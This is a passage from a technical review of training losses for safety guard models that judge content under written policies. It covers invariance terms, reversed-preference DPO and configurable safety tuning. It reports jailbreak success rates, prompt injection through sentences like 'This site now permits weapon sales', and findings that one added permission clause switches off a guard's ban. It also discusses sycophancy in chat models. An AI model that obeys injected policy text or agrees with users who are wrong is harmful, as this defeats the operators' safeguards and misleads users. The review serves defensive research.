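$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|.$$

This is an average absolute difference rather than a KL divergence, but it serves the same purpose. The method uses no human labels. It sets the target by combining the guard's own scores, so the combining rule determines whether training spreads the right verdict or the wrong one.

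Suppose a harmful response has five versions with safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, just high enough to count as safe, although the guard judged three of the five versions unsafe. Training towards the mean would teach the guard to pass all five. The median, 0.30, gives the correct verdict of unsafe, but it would fail if the guard misjudged three versions instead of two.

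In the experiments, mean targets often produced the fewest flips, partly by raising scores overall. For some models, no response remained in the "confidently unsafe" range. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% to 1.3% in relative terms with mean targets and by 0.6% to 1.5% with median targets, averaged over the larger and the smaller models.

Pinneri and Louizos propose instead choosing the target based on the shape of the score distribution, after converting the scores to log-odds. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 in the example. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. With these targets, flip rates fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose for five of the six models and was almost unchanged for the other. But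 the rule is cautious only when most of the scores are right. If a guard wrongly scores four versions as safe and correctly scores one as unsafe, the 75th percentile target pulls the correct score towards "safe".

The gains carried over unevenly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips became rarer for responses the guards had confidently called unsafe, but three of the six models flipped more often on responses they had confidently called safe.

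Some of the paraphrases were not equivalent either. The larger Llama Guard gave one pair, "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards. But the second sentence lets authorised people in, and in a policy that rewording would add an exception to a ban. An invariance term for policies therefore needs stricter checks on its rewordings, such as the three-person review that Weng and colleagues used.

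### Learning from the model's own answers

An invariance term can use answers prepared in advance or answers that the model writes during training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared the two in chat models in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. One task concerned sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. A clean prompt asks a multiple-choice question, and an altered prompt adds a claim that a wrong option is correct. The model should give the same answer to both.

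The offline method collects a model's answers to the clean prompts and fine-tunes the model to give those answers to the altered prompts. In on-policy training, the model answers the altered prompt itself. A frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt then assigns a probability to each token of that answer. The training signal for token $t$ of an answer $y$ is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q),$$

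where $q$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde q$ the altered one and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before $y_t$. Averaged over the model's own answers, this estimates a KL divergence from the frozen copy. The frozen copy looks like a reference term, but because it sees a different prompt, the penalty teaches invariance.

Across three model families, models gave sycophantic answers 15.4% of the time without training, 11.2% with the offline method and 8.1% with the on-policy one. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests. But when an attacker model was trained against each defence, it broke through on 12% and 4% of requests for two Qwen models trained offline, and on 0% and 1% for the same models trained on-policy. For a third model, the two methods were about equally secure, but offline training made it refuse far more harmless requests.

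Han and colleagues conclude that models trained offline tend to memorise the surface forms of their examples. The offline models did well on familiar attacks and worse on new ones, which fits this explanation, but the experiments don't isolate memorisation as the cause. A guard trained on a fixed set of policy rewordings might likewise learn to ignore those rewordings but still react to new ones. Offline training's disadvantage would probably be smaller for a guard that outputs a single token, because its answer contains no long passage to imitate.

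The frozen copy also limits what the method can teach. If the copy gives the wrong verdict under the original wording, training carries the mistake over to every rewording. Han and colleagues note that the method adds no new knowledge and needs a clean prompt that already produces the right behaviour.

They also used it in a third task, where only the frozen copy had a safety fact in its prompt, so the model in training learned to act as if the fact were always there. Giving the policy only to a guard's frozen copy would be harmful, because it would build that one policy into the guard's weights and strengthen the content prior.

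### When the pair is a real flip

An invariance term is suitable only when both inputs should get the same verdict. On a real flip pair, it rewards the failure that flip training is meant to fix, because it is lowest when the guard gives the rifle post the same probability on the marketplace and the forum. Without labels, nothing in the loss counteracts this.

If a flip pair is mistaken for a rewording, the KL penalty pulls its two verdicts together, and cross-entropy on the correct verdicts only partly counteracts this. Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy on both verdicts plus $\lambda$ times the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. At $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the guard gives the same verdict a probability of about 0.67 under one policy and 0.33 under the other. At $\lambda = 10$, these probabilities are about 0.52 and 0.48, so close that a slight content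 prior is enough to make one of the verdicts wrong. A few flip pairs among the rewordings would do disproportionate damage because they lie near the policy's boundary, where the guard most needs to notice a changed clause.

Recent methods guard against this by sorting pairs before applying the KL penalty. *TrustJev* (2026), which trains models to follow a trusted policy while reading untrusted documents, uses a symmetric KL penalty only for pairs with a checked invariance relation, such as an input with and without an injected instruction that leaves the relevant facts unchanged. When an edit changes the correct answer, a separate loss trains the model to give the original answer a larger advantage on the original input than on the edited one. Like the pair margin, this loss is directional. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) likewise applies a Jensen–Shannon penalty only across prompt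 templates that keep the label.

Checking the answers is another safeguard. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), a study of questions about images, gives a bonus for consistency only if both answers are correct, so a model that repeats the same mistake gets no bonus. The rule would also protect a guard if a flip pair were mistakenly included among the rewordings, provided each half had its own correct label. The correct verdicts for a flip pair differ, so giving both halves the same verdict would never earn the bonus.

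## Preference tuning with reversed preferences

DPO learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Most preference data reflects a single standard, so a model can learn which answers people like without checking the policy. One remedy is to reuse each pair of answers under a second policy that reverses the preference. This method was developed for chat models, which write long answers, but it is simple to apply when the answer is a one-word verdict.

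### One pair of answers, two preferences

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to pick the lock on a neighbour's shed, and we have two answers, a refusal and an explanation. The refusal is better under a system prompt that requires caution, but the explanation is better under one that requires uncensored help. The same two answers therefore give two training examples, one for each system prompt, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

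In Configurable Safety Tuning, Gallego derived the loss by assuming that the two system prompts are exact opposites. Write $x$ for the request, $p^+$ for the cautious prompt, $p^-$ for the permissive one, $y^+$ for the cautious answer and $y^-$ for the uncensored one. With $\succ$ for "is better than", the assumption is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x,p^+) = 1 - P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x,p^-) = P(y^- \succ y^+ \mid x,p^-).$$

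The DPO formula itself stays the same and runs once on each example. Let $h(y \mid x,p) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,p)}$, which measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer above the reference model's. The loss on both examples is then

$$L_{\text{rev}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[h(y^+ \mid x,p^+) - h(y^- \mid x,p^+)]\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(\beta[h(y^- \mid x,p^-) - h(y^+ \mid x,p^-)]\bigr).$$

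The model writes an uncensored reply, then criticises it and rewrites it as a safe one. The same two texts serve both prompts, so the second example takes almost no extra work to produce.

The assumption fails when both prompts call for the same answer, as they do for a question about soup. Reversing the preference in that case would train the model to give the worse answer under one of the prompts. Gallego used adversarial requests for harmful content, where it is reasonable to treat the prompts as opposites.

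### Twelve per cent against a hundred

Gallego tested two open models, OpenHermes (7 billion parameters) and SOLAR (10.7 billion). The permissive prompt was "You are an uncensored AI assistant", and the cautious one described an assistant that avoids illegal or harmful content. GPT-4 judged whether each answer fitted its prompt. Plain DPO used the same answers but only the cautious prompt.

| Model and training | Followed the cautious prompt (%) | Followed the permissive prompt (%) |
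|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, untrained | 73 | 85 |
| OpenHermes, plain DPO | 96 | 12 |
| OpenHermes, reversed pairs | 100 | 100 |
| SOLAR, untrained | 88 | 65 |
| SOLAR, plain DPO | 100 | 0 |
| SOLAR, reversed pairs | 100 | 96 |

After plain DPO, OpenHermes followed the permissive prompt 12% of the time, compared with 100% after DPO with reversed pairs. The model had followed the prompt 85% of the time before DPO, so most of that difference is damage from plain DPO. Training under one standard had taught both models to refuse regardless of the prompt, which is the chat-model version of a content prior.

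In a second experiment, Gallego added a task in which the model answers either as an honest assistant or as a fictional persona. OpenHermes trained on reversed pairs followed the permissive prompt 92% of the time and the other three prompts every time. The untrained SOLAR followed the permissive prompt 65% of the time in the first experiment but 38% in the second, so small differences between these scores mean little.

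Two fixed, opposite prompts are an easy case because the same two sentences appear in training and in the test. The model only has to recognise the word "uncensored", and a pair of code words would work as well. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) uses such code words as control tokens in the system prompt to select constructive, unfiltered or refusing behaviour. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on these tokens matched the safety of fine-tuning followed by DPO, so switching between a few fixed modes doesn't seem to need preference tuning. A guard has a harder task because it must apply rules it has never seen, such as the hunting forum's rule on licences.

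*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, a later paper by Gallego, goes from two opposite settings to several. A stronger model writes answers meant to score low, moderate or extremely high on a rubric, then condenses each rubric and target score into a short system prompt. Two answers with different targets again make two examples with opposite preferences. Training on only 900 examples raised the share of answers that reached the intended level by 9 to 26 percentage points across five models, including from 60% to 83% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The rubrics concerned writing style rather than safety, and the test used the same system prompts as the training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with unfamiliar rules.

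### Scoring answers under many configurations

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on a much wider range of written instructions, which they call safety configurations. Each training configuration allows some of eight risk categories, such as violence or privacy violations, and forbids the rest. There are 256 possible combinations, and writing each one with ten handwritten templates gives 2,560 different texts.

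They gave each request four configurations: one that allows nothing, one that allows only some of the risks the request raises, one that allows all of those risks and more, and one that overlaps with them only partly or not at all. GPT-4o and a version of it with the safety training removed wrote several answers to each request. A judge model then listed the risks in each answer and checked whether it addressed the request. Each answer receives penalty points:

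- 0.1 for each allowed risk category it contains
- 1 for not addressing the request
- 3 for each forbidden risk category it contains

The chosen answer must contain no forbidden risk, and the rejected answer must have a higher penalty. One of their examples is a request for help with stealing someone's identity, where an answer with instructions involves both financial crime and a privacy violation. The scoring rule gives these penalties:

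| Configuration allows | Instructions | Refusal | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1 | Refusal |
| Financial crime | 3.1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Financial crime and privacy violations | 0.2 | 1 | Instructions |

The preference reverses only when the configuration allows every risk in the answer. Here the rule determines whether a change of prompt reverses the preference, whereas Gallego assumes that it does. The data can therefore include configuration changes that don't affect the preference, such as the one between the first two rows. Even an answer with all eight risks ranks above a refusal if the configuration allows them all, because eight times 0.1 is less than 1.

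The resulting dataset had 122,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the chosen answers, then applied DPO. They left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training so that they could test the model on configurations it hadn't seen. An answer's main score is its helpfulness, rated from 0 to 1, with the sign made negative if the answer violates the configuration. Refusals score zero.

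| Method | Score, seen | Score, unseen | Helpful but forbidden, seen (%) | Helpful but forbidden, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt, no training | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 0.238 | 0.189 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2 | 8.0 |

Fine-tuning on chosen answers made the model more helpful in general, including where the configuration forbade it. DPO then cut forbidden answers by more than two thirds on seen configurations and by about half on unseen ones. The trained model scores about 0.23 higher than the untrained model on seen configurations and 0.20 higher on unseen ones, so most of the improvement carried over. Both models score lower on unseen configurations than on seen ones.

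GPT-4o helped write the training answers and also judged this test. A human check on CoSApien, a human-written set of 200 requests under five configurations, supports the result. One annotator found that 77% of the trained model's answers were helpful and permitted, and 8% were helpful but forbidden. The CoSApien configurations make finer distinctions than the training configurations. For example, the one for a games studio permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

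These scores don't measure how often the model answers the same request correctly under two opposing configurations, as PSS would. Training with LoRA adapters in both stages scored 0.280 on seen configurations, well below the 0.408 from updating all the weights. CoPE is also a LoRA adapter, though a one-character verdict is probably easier to learn than a whole style of answering.

If a model follows its safety configuration, whoever writes the configuration controls the model's safety. Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised users submit configurations, that the provider review them, and that everyone else use only a version of the model with the configuration already in place. They also warn of prompt injection, in which a user tries to change the configuration through a message. The same problem arises for a guard when a post contains a sentence such as "This site now permits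 weapon sales".

### DPO on a one-word verdict

For a guard, $y^+$ can be the verdict "violates" and $y^-$ the verdict "allowed". The difference inside the DPO formula then becomes

$$h(\text{violates} \mid x,p) - h(\text{allowed} \mid x,p) = s(x,p) - s_{\text{ref}}(x,p),$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-odds. Call this change $u(x,p)$. On the rifle post, with the marketplace's policy as $p^+$ and the forum's as $p^-$, the reversed loss is

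$$L_{\text{rev}} = \log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta u(x,p^+)}\bigr) + \log\bigl(1+e^{\,\beta u(x,p^-)}\bigr).$$

This is a logistic loss on the change in log-odds. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives both verdicts equal probability, it equals the cross-entropy on the two verdicts. This connection to cross-entropy holds for DPO in general. *C2-DPO* (2025) recovers the DPO loss from cross-entropy with a label of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as logistic prediction of which answer people prefer.

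Subtracting the reference changes the path of training. Like the pair margin, the reversed loss starts by pushing the two scores apart equally, however strong the content prior is. If the reference scores the rifle post 3 on both sites, the initial derivatives of the reversed loss are $-\beta/2$ for the marketplace score and $\beta/2$ for the forum score, whereas nearly all of the initial gradient of cross-entropy would be on the forum score.

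The reversed loss also tends to leave the content prior unchanged. For a fixed gap between the two scores, the loss is lowest when they are symmetric around the midpoint of the reference model's scores rather than around zero, so it can fall for some time before either verdict changes.

The usual choice of $\beta$ causes trouble for operators who set a threshold. If a share $\eta$ of labellers would say "violates", the score that minimises the expected loss is

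$$s = s_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 0.9$, cross-entropy gives log-odds of 2.2, whereas DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, gives log-odds 22 above the reference model's. An operator can no longer use probabilities that extreme to identify doubtful cases. Where labellers are evenly split, DPO keeps the reference model's verdict, while cross-entropy gives a probability of one half.

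*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* also points out that both answers can lose probability while their ratio improves. In a guard, the lost probability could go to a token that is neither verdict, such as the first word of an apology. A cross-entropy loss on the verdict prevents this.

### When DPO ignores the image

All the methods so far use response-side preferences, which compare two answers under one policy. An experiment with image question answering shows how these preferences can fail. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preferences between answers to questions about images, then trained the model again with every image removed from the data. The second model did about as well as the first on a test of hallucination, meaning claims that the image contradicts.

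DPO had apparently learned which answers sound better without using the images. More data of the same kind did not help. Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image differs. The correct answer should gain more probability with the original image $m$ than with a damaged one $m'$, which they made by random cropping. For a question $q$ and answer $y$, the extra term is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m',q)}\right).$$

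A second addition, the anchor, penalises the model if the correct answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. On a scale from zero to six, the model scored 2.11 before preference tuning, 2.28 after plain DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. The mDPO score fell to 2.36 without the image comparison and to 2.50 without the anchor. On another benchmark, the mDPO model mentioned 67% of the objects in the images, compared with 74% for plain DPO, so some of the drop in hallucination may come from saying less.

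Using a random image instead of the crop as the rejected image lowered the score to 2.81. On another test, it raised the share of answers with an invented object from 27% to 41%. A random image is too easy to tell apart from the right one. By analogy, a guard would learn more from an edited copy of a policy than from an unrelated policy.

Reversed pairs are another way to keep a model from ignoring the image. The original data gave one preference per image, so a model could fit it without using the image. If the same two answers appear again with a different image and the preference reversed, a model that ignores the image gets one of the two comparisons wrong. If the reference model also ignores the image, the combined loss on the two comparisons can't fall below $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, the same floor as for cross-entropy on a flip pair.

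Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, train on exactly this structure. They match each image with a similar one, take the correct answer for each, and train the model to prefer each answer under its own image. They also add a term that penalises any difference in size between the two preference gaps, which would suit a guard badly. For verdicts, this term amounts to $(u(x,p^+) + u(x,p^-))^2$, which is zero when the midpoint of the two scores stays where the reference model had it, so it would preserve the reference model's content prior.

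### Policies in place of images

Substituting policies for images in mDPO's extra term gives a policy-side preference, which compares one verdict under two policies. "Violates" is a better verdict on the rifle post under the marketplace's policy than under the forum's, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[h(\text{violates} \mid x,p^+) - h(\text{violates} \mid x,p^-)]\bigr).$$

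This is no longer strictly DPO, because the two prompts differ and the prompt-only term in DPO's reward, $\beta\log Z$, does not cancel. It leaves $\beta\log\frac{Z(x,p^+)}{Z(x,p^-)}$. Liu, Song and colleagues raise this objection to mDPO and similar methods. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the missing term as an offset that shifts the decision boundary by a different amount for each example.

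With only two verdicts, one can see how large the offset gets. Suppose the reference gives "violates" a probability of 0.95 under both policies, and the correct verdict earns a reward $3\beta$ higher than the wrong one. Then

$$Z(x,p^+) = 0.95e^3 + 0.05 \approx 19.1, \qquad Z(x,p^-) = 0.95 + 0.05e^3 \approx 1.95,$$

and the log of their ratio is about 2.28. The reward for "violates" differs by $3\beta$ between the two policies, but in a guard trained to the optimum of DPO's underlying objective, the difference in square brackets is only 0.72. The loss would therefore underrate that guard and keep pushing it. The offset is zero when the reference is undecided under both policies, so it comes from the content prior.

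Deng and colleagues remove the offset by giving the model both images at once and specifying which one to answer about, so the two answers share a prompt. A guard could similarly receive both policies and an instruction specifying which to apply, but this would lengthen prompts and create a mismatch with ordinary use, where the guard receives only one policy. Deng and colleagues add a further loss to address the equivalent mismatch for images.

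*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) instead compares instruction-answer pairs by their joint probability. This method's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. A guard trained this way could lower its loss by making the text of one policy more probable, without changing any verdict.

Using both verdicts is a simpler repair. "Violates" should gain more under the marketplace's policy, and "allowed" should gain more under the forum's. Adding the two differences inside a single comparison gives

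$$L_{\text{both}} = \log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})}\bigr),$$

where $\Delta = s(x,p^+) - s(x,p^-)$ is the gap from the pair margin and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's gap. The offsets of the two differences are equal and opposite, so they cancel. *IOPO* (2024) has a similar design for complex instructions, where it trains a model to prefer two matched pairs of instruction and answer over the two mismatched ones.

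With $\beta = 1$, this is the smooth version of the pair margin, $\log(1+e^{m-\Delta})$, with $m = \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference ignores the policy, the margin is zero. If the reference separates the two policies in the wrong direction, the margin is negative, so the loss asks for less on the very pairs that need the most correction. The table compares the losses on a flip pair:

| Loss | What training raises | Best midpoint of the two scores, for a fixed gap |
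|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $s(x,p^+)$ and $-s(x,p^-)$ | Zero |
| Reversed DPO | $u(x,p^+)$ and $-u(x,p^-)$ | The reference's midpoint |
| Policy-side preference, both verdicts | $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ | No preference |
| Pair margin | $\Delta$, up to $m$ | No preference |

A fixed margin could do nearly everything the reference model does here, with less computation. No published guard model appears to use the policy-side loss with a reference model.

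### A test on written guidelines

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) tested the version without a reference model directly on text. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to judge a chatbot's reply under written safety guidelines and output a score that can serve as a reward when training other models. For the same reply under a strict and a lenient guideline, they applied a logistic loss to the difference in log-odds, which is the smooth pair margin. (The printed formula has the two guidelines reversed, which looks like a slip, since the trained model gives replies higher safety scores under permissive rules.) They also trained the model with ordinary classification.

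To make the guidelines, a language model listed the kinds of content within a harm category, such as severed body parts under violence, and ranked them by severity. It then wrote guidelines that each forbid only the kinds above a different severity cut-off. Because the guidelines sometimes didn't match the intended cut-off, Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if a classifier's verdicts showed, with 95% confidence, that the stricter guideline catches over 95% of what the looser one catches. Two of them checked 100 of the remaining pairs and agreed with the intended order for 85%.

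The guidelines in each pair differ in strictness, but many of the pairs are not flip pairs, because both guidelines may forbid the reply. In those cases nothing justifies demanding a fixed gap, which probably explains why adding a margin lowered a smaller model's F1 on CoSApien from 89.0% with $m = 0$ to 84.2% with $m = 0.5$ and 75.7% with $m = 1$. Real flip pairs do require a gap, and a stronger content prior requires a wider one, so this result is not evidence against using a margin on them.

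Jiang and colleagues also added their two kinds of training data, the strictness pairs and a set of edited policies, one at a time. Some of the edited policies included an invented rule that the reply breaks, and the model learned the updated label for each edited policy by classification. DynaBench is the test set from the DynaGuard paper.

| Training data | Guideline pairs in the right order (%) | F1, CoSApien (%) | F1, DynaBench (%) |
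|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 58.3 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| Strictness pairs | 76.2 | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Strictness pairs and edited policies | 78.2 | 94.6 | 75.8 |

The strictness pairs taught the model which guideline should give the higher score, but its verdicts on CoSApien stayed about as accurate as before, as one would expect from a loss that depends only on the gap between two scores. The large gain on CoSApien came with the edited policies and their new labels. No run used the edited policies alone, so it is unclear whether the strictness pairs add anything once the model has contradictory labels.

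CoSApien is also a weak test of whether a model reads the policy. Each request appears under only one configuration, and Llama Guard 3 scored 84.0% on it, compared with 13.1% on DynaBench. The untrained Llama model scored 73.4% on DynaBench, so the complete recipe gained only 2.4 points there.

Jiang and colleagues also used replies that break exactly one rule to test how the finished model uses its guidelines. The model answered "unsafe" 84% of the time with the rule in place and still about 72% of the time after they deleted it. When they instead replaced the rule with one that permits the content, the figure fell to about 14%, so the model responds far more to explicit permission than to a missing rule.

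They also put a ban and a permission for the same content into one policy. For privacy violations, the model flagged 96% of replies under the ban alone and 9% under both clauses. For financial crime, the rates were 94% and 83%. In some categories, then, someone can switch off a ban by adding one sentence to the policy.

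## Combining the terms in one objective

Cross-entropy, a pair term, DPO and a KL penalty can all go into one loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{pair}} L_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_{\text{DPO}} L_{\text{rev}} + \lambda_{\text{inv}} L_{\text{inv}}.$$

$L_{\text{pair}}$ is either the pair margin or the policy-side preference with both verdicts, $L_{\text{rev}}$ is response-side DPO, $L_{\text{inv}}$ is the KL penalty between two wordings of a policy, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The objective omits a KL separation term because maximising a divergence has neither a direction nor an upper limit. No published guard model appears to combine all four terms, although researchers have tested several of them in smaller combinations.

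Each term needs different data:

| Term | Training data |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Every labelled row, including content with the same verdict under every policy |
| Pair term | Flip pairs only |
| Response-side DPO | Rows with a known correct verdict, especially ones the guard gets wrong |
| Invariance term | The same content under a policy and a checked rewording of it; no label needed |

Mixing these up does harm, because the invariance term works against real flips and the pair margin works against policies that agree.

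Response-side DPO is probably unnecessary for a guard that answers with a single token, because in that case it has nearly the same effect as cross-entropy. It is more useful for a guard that writes out its reasoning, because it can compare two complete answers.

*IOPO* combines response-side and policy-side preferences in one comparison, and scored on average 2.5% higher than DPO on instruction-following tests. With only two verdicts, however, its formula reduces to the policy-side preference, so a safety classifier would still need cross-entropy.

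### One training step on the rifle post

Suppose a guard's log-odds of blocking the rifle post start at +3 under the marketplace's ban and +2 under the hunting forum's policy. These are probabilities of 95% and 88%, so the guard blocks the post on both sites. One training step then lowers the forum score to +0.5 and leaves the marketplace score at +3.

The table shows how each loss changes. DPO uses the starting guard as its reference. The "push" is the derivative of the loss with respect to the forum score, so a larger number means a stronger push towards "allowed". These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a trained model.

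| Term | Loss before | Loss after | Push before | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, forum row | 2.13 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Pair margin, $m = 2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Response-side DPO, forum row, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.621 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Response-side DPO, forum row, $\beta = 1$ | 0.693 | 0.201 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Policy-side preference, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.621 | 0.050 | 0.046 |

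After the step, the forum verdict is still wrong, with a 62% probability of "violates". The pair margin's gradient is now zero because the gap between the scores is 2.5. The gradient from DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ is about one thirteenth of the cross-entropy gradient. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO gradient starts larger but shrinks by nearly two thirds before the verdict is right.

The invariance term doesn't correct the verdict either. Suppose a rewording of the forum's policy also starts with a score of +2. If its score falls to +0.5 along with the original's, the penalty is zero and both wordings give the wrong verdict. If it stays at +2, the penalty is 0.22 nats and pulls the score down towards +0.5, but not below it.

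All these terms except cross-entropy are relative. The pair margin compares two policies, DPO compares the guard with its reference, and the invariance term compares two wordings. These terms set the difference in score between policies. Cross-entropy is absolute. It depends on where the score lies relative to zero, so it sets where the threshold falls. The anchor in mDPO can't replace cross-entropy, because it only stops the correct answer from becoming less likely than it was under the reference.

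With unanimous labels, DPO would eventually push the forum score below zero, because its loss keeps falling as the score falls. With divided labels, DPO alone makes the probabilities too extreme, but adding cross-entropy largely prevents this. If 90% of labellers would allow the post on the forum, the equally weighted sum of the two losses with $\beta = 0.1$ is lowest at log-odds of −2.6. That is a 7% probability of "violates", which the operator can still use to set a threshold.

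Moving the threshold is an easier fix, but it corrects every post by the same amount, and the correction needed varies with each post's content prior. After the step, any threshold between 0.5 and 3 gives the right verdict on the rifle post on both sites. But if the beer advert scores +0.4 under the youth club's policy, which forbids it, all of those thresholds would wrongly allow the advert.

### Adding a likelihood term to DPO

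Combining a relative term with an absolute one is an old idea in preference tuning. SLiC-HF, a method from 2023, added cross-entropy on a good answer to a margin between the chosen and rejected answers, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The usual version for DPO is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid q),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer to the prompt $q$ and $\alpha$ is a weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the extra term keeps the chosen text likely in absolute terms, not just more likely than the rejected text.

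Developers use this combination in practice. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which covers a family of chat models, gives the likelihood term a weight of 0.2 and calls it "crucial for performance". *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a model that writes a critique of an answer and then a judgement, which makes it more similar to a guard than a chat model is. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. They applied the term only to the chosen critiques and judgements, to avoid making poor ones more likely.

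Controlled comparisons on chat models show smaller benefits. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study the problem in the rifle example, which they call "premature satisfaction". If the reference prefers the rejected answer, DPO's training signal weakens once the model improves on the reference, even if the model still prefers the rejected answer. In a large preference dataset, the reference preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs, even after preference training.

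Yuan and colleagues tried five weights for the likelihood term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 worked best. At that weight, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the unadjusted win rate stayed at 21.9%. The model gave the chosen answer the higher probability on 56.3% of held-out pairs, up only slightly from 55.9%.

Their own method, HyPO, changes the reference instead. Let $a$ be the model's log-odds for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. The loss is

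$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[\,a - \max(0, a_{\text{ref}})\,]\bigr).$$

When the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, HyPO treats the reference as neutral. Otherwise, it uses the reference as ordinary DPO does. HyPO raised the adjusted win rate to 28.8% and the share of correctly ordered pairs to 60.4%.

In the rifle example, the reference's log-odds for the correct forum verdict are −2, so HyPO replaces them with zero. With $\beta = 1$, its loss on the forum row is exactly cross-entropy. However, HyPO also trains the model strongly toward a wrong label when the reference was right. Ordinary DPO would do less damage on false flips.

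Too much weight on the likelihood term causes a different problem. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that the combined push on the log-probability of the chosen answer is

$$\beta\,\sigma(r_l - r_w) + \alpha,$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, that is, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference's. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO, and its share grows as DPO's push fades. In a deliberately long training run, the combination drove the probability of chosen answers towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference.

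The same paper's benchmark results are mixed. Adding the likelihood term raised scores on an instruction-following test from 25.25 to 25.95 for a half-billion-parameter model and from 72.73 to 73.53 for a seven-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 27.45% to 26.91%. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

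An absolute term should help a guard more than these results suggest. A chat model can make a chosen answer more likely by taking probability from other texts, without making the rejected answer less likely. A guard has only two verdicts, so raising the probability of "allowed" lowers that of "violates". Moving away from the reference is also less of a concern on a flip pair, because training has to overcome the reference's content prior.

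The closest evidence from guard models supports the same conclusion. In Jiang and colleagues' test on CoSApien, verdicts improved only when the researchers added edited policies with new labels.

### When the model cannot fit every preference

DPO's derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so changing one answer's probability often changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out the consequences of this limit. In statistics, an estimator is misspecified if the true value lies outside the set it can choose from.

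DPO provably picks the reward closest to the true one among those the model can represent. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the preferences that the two rewards predict, weighted by how often each pair of answers appears in the data. If the model can represent the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons the researchers collected.

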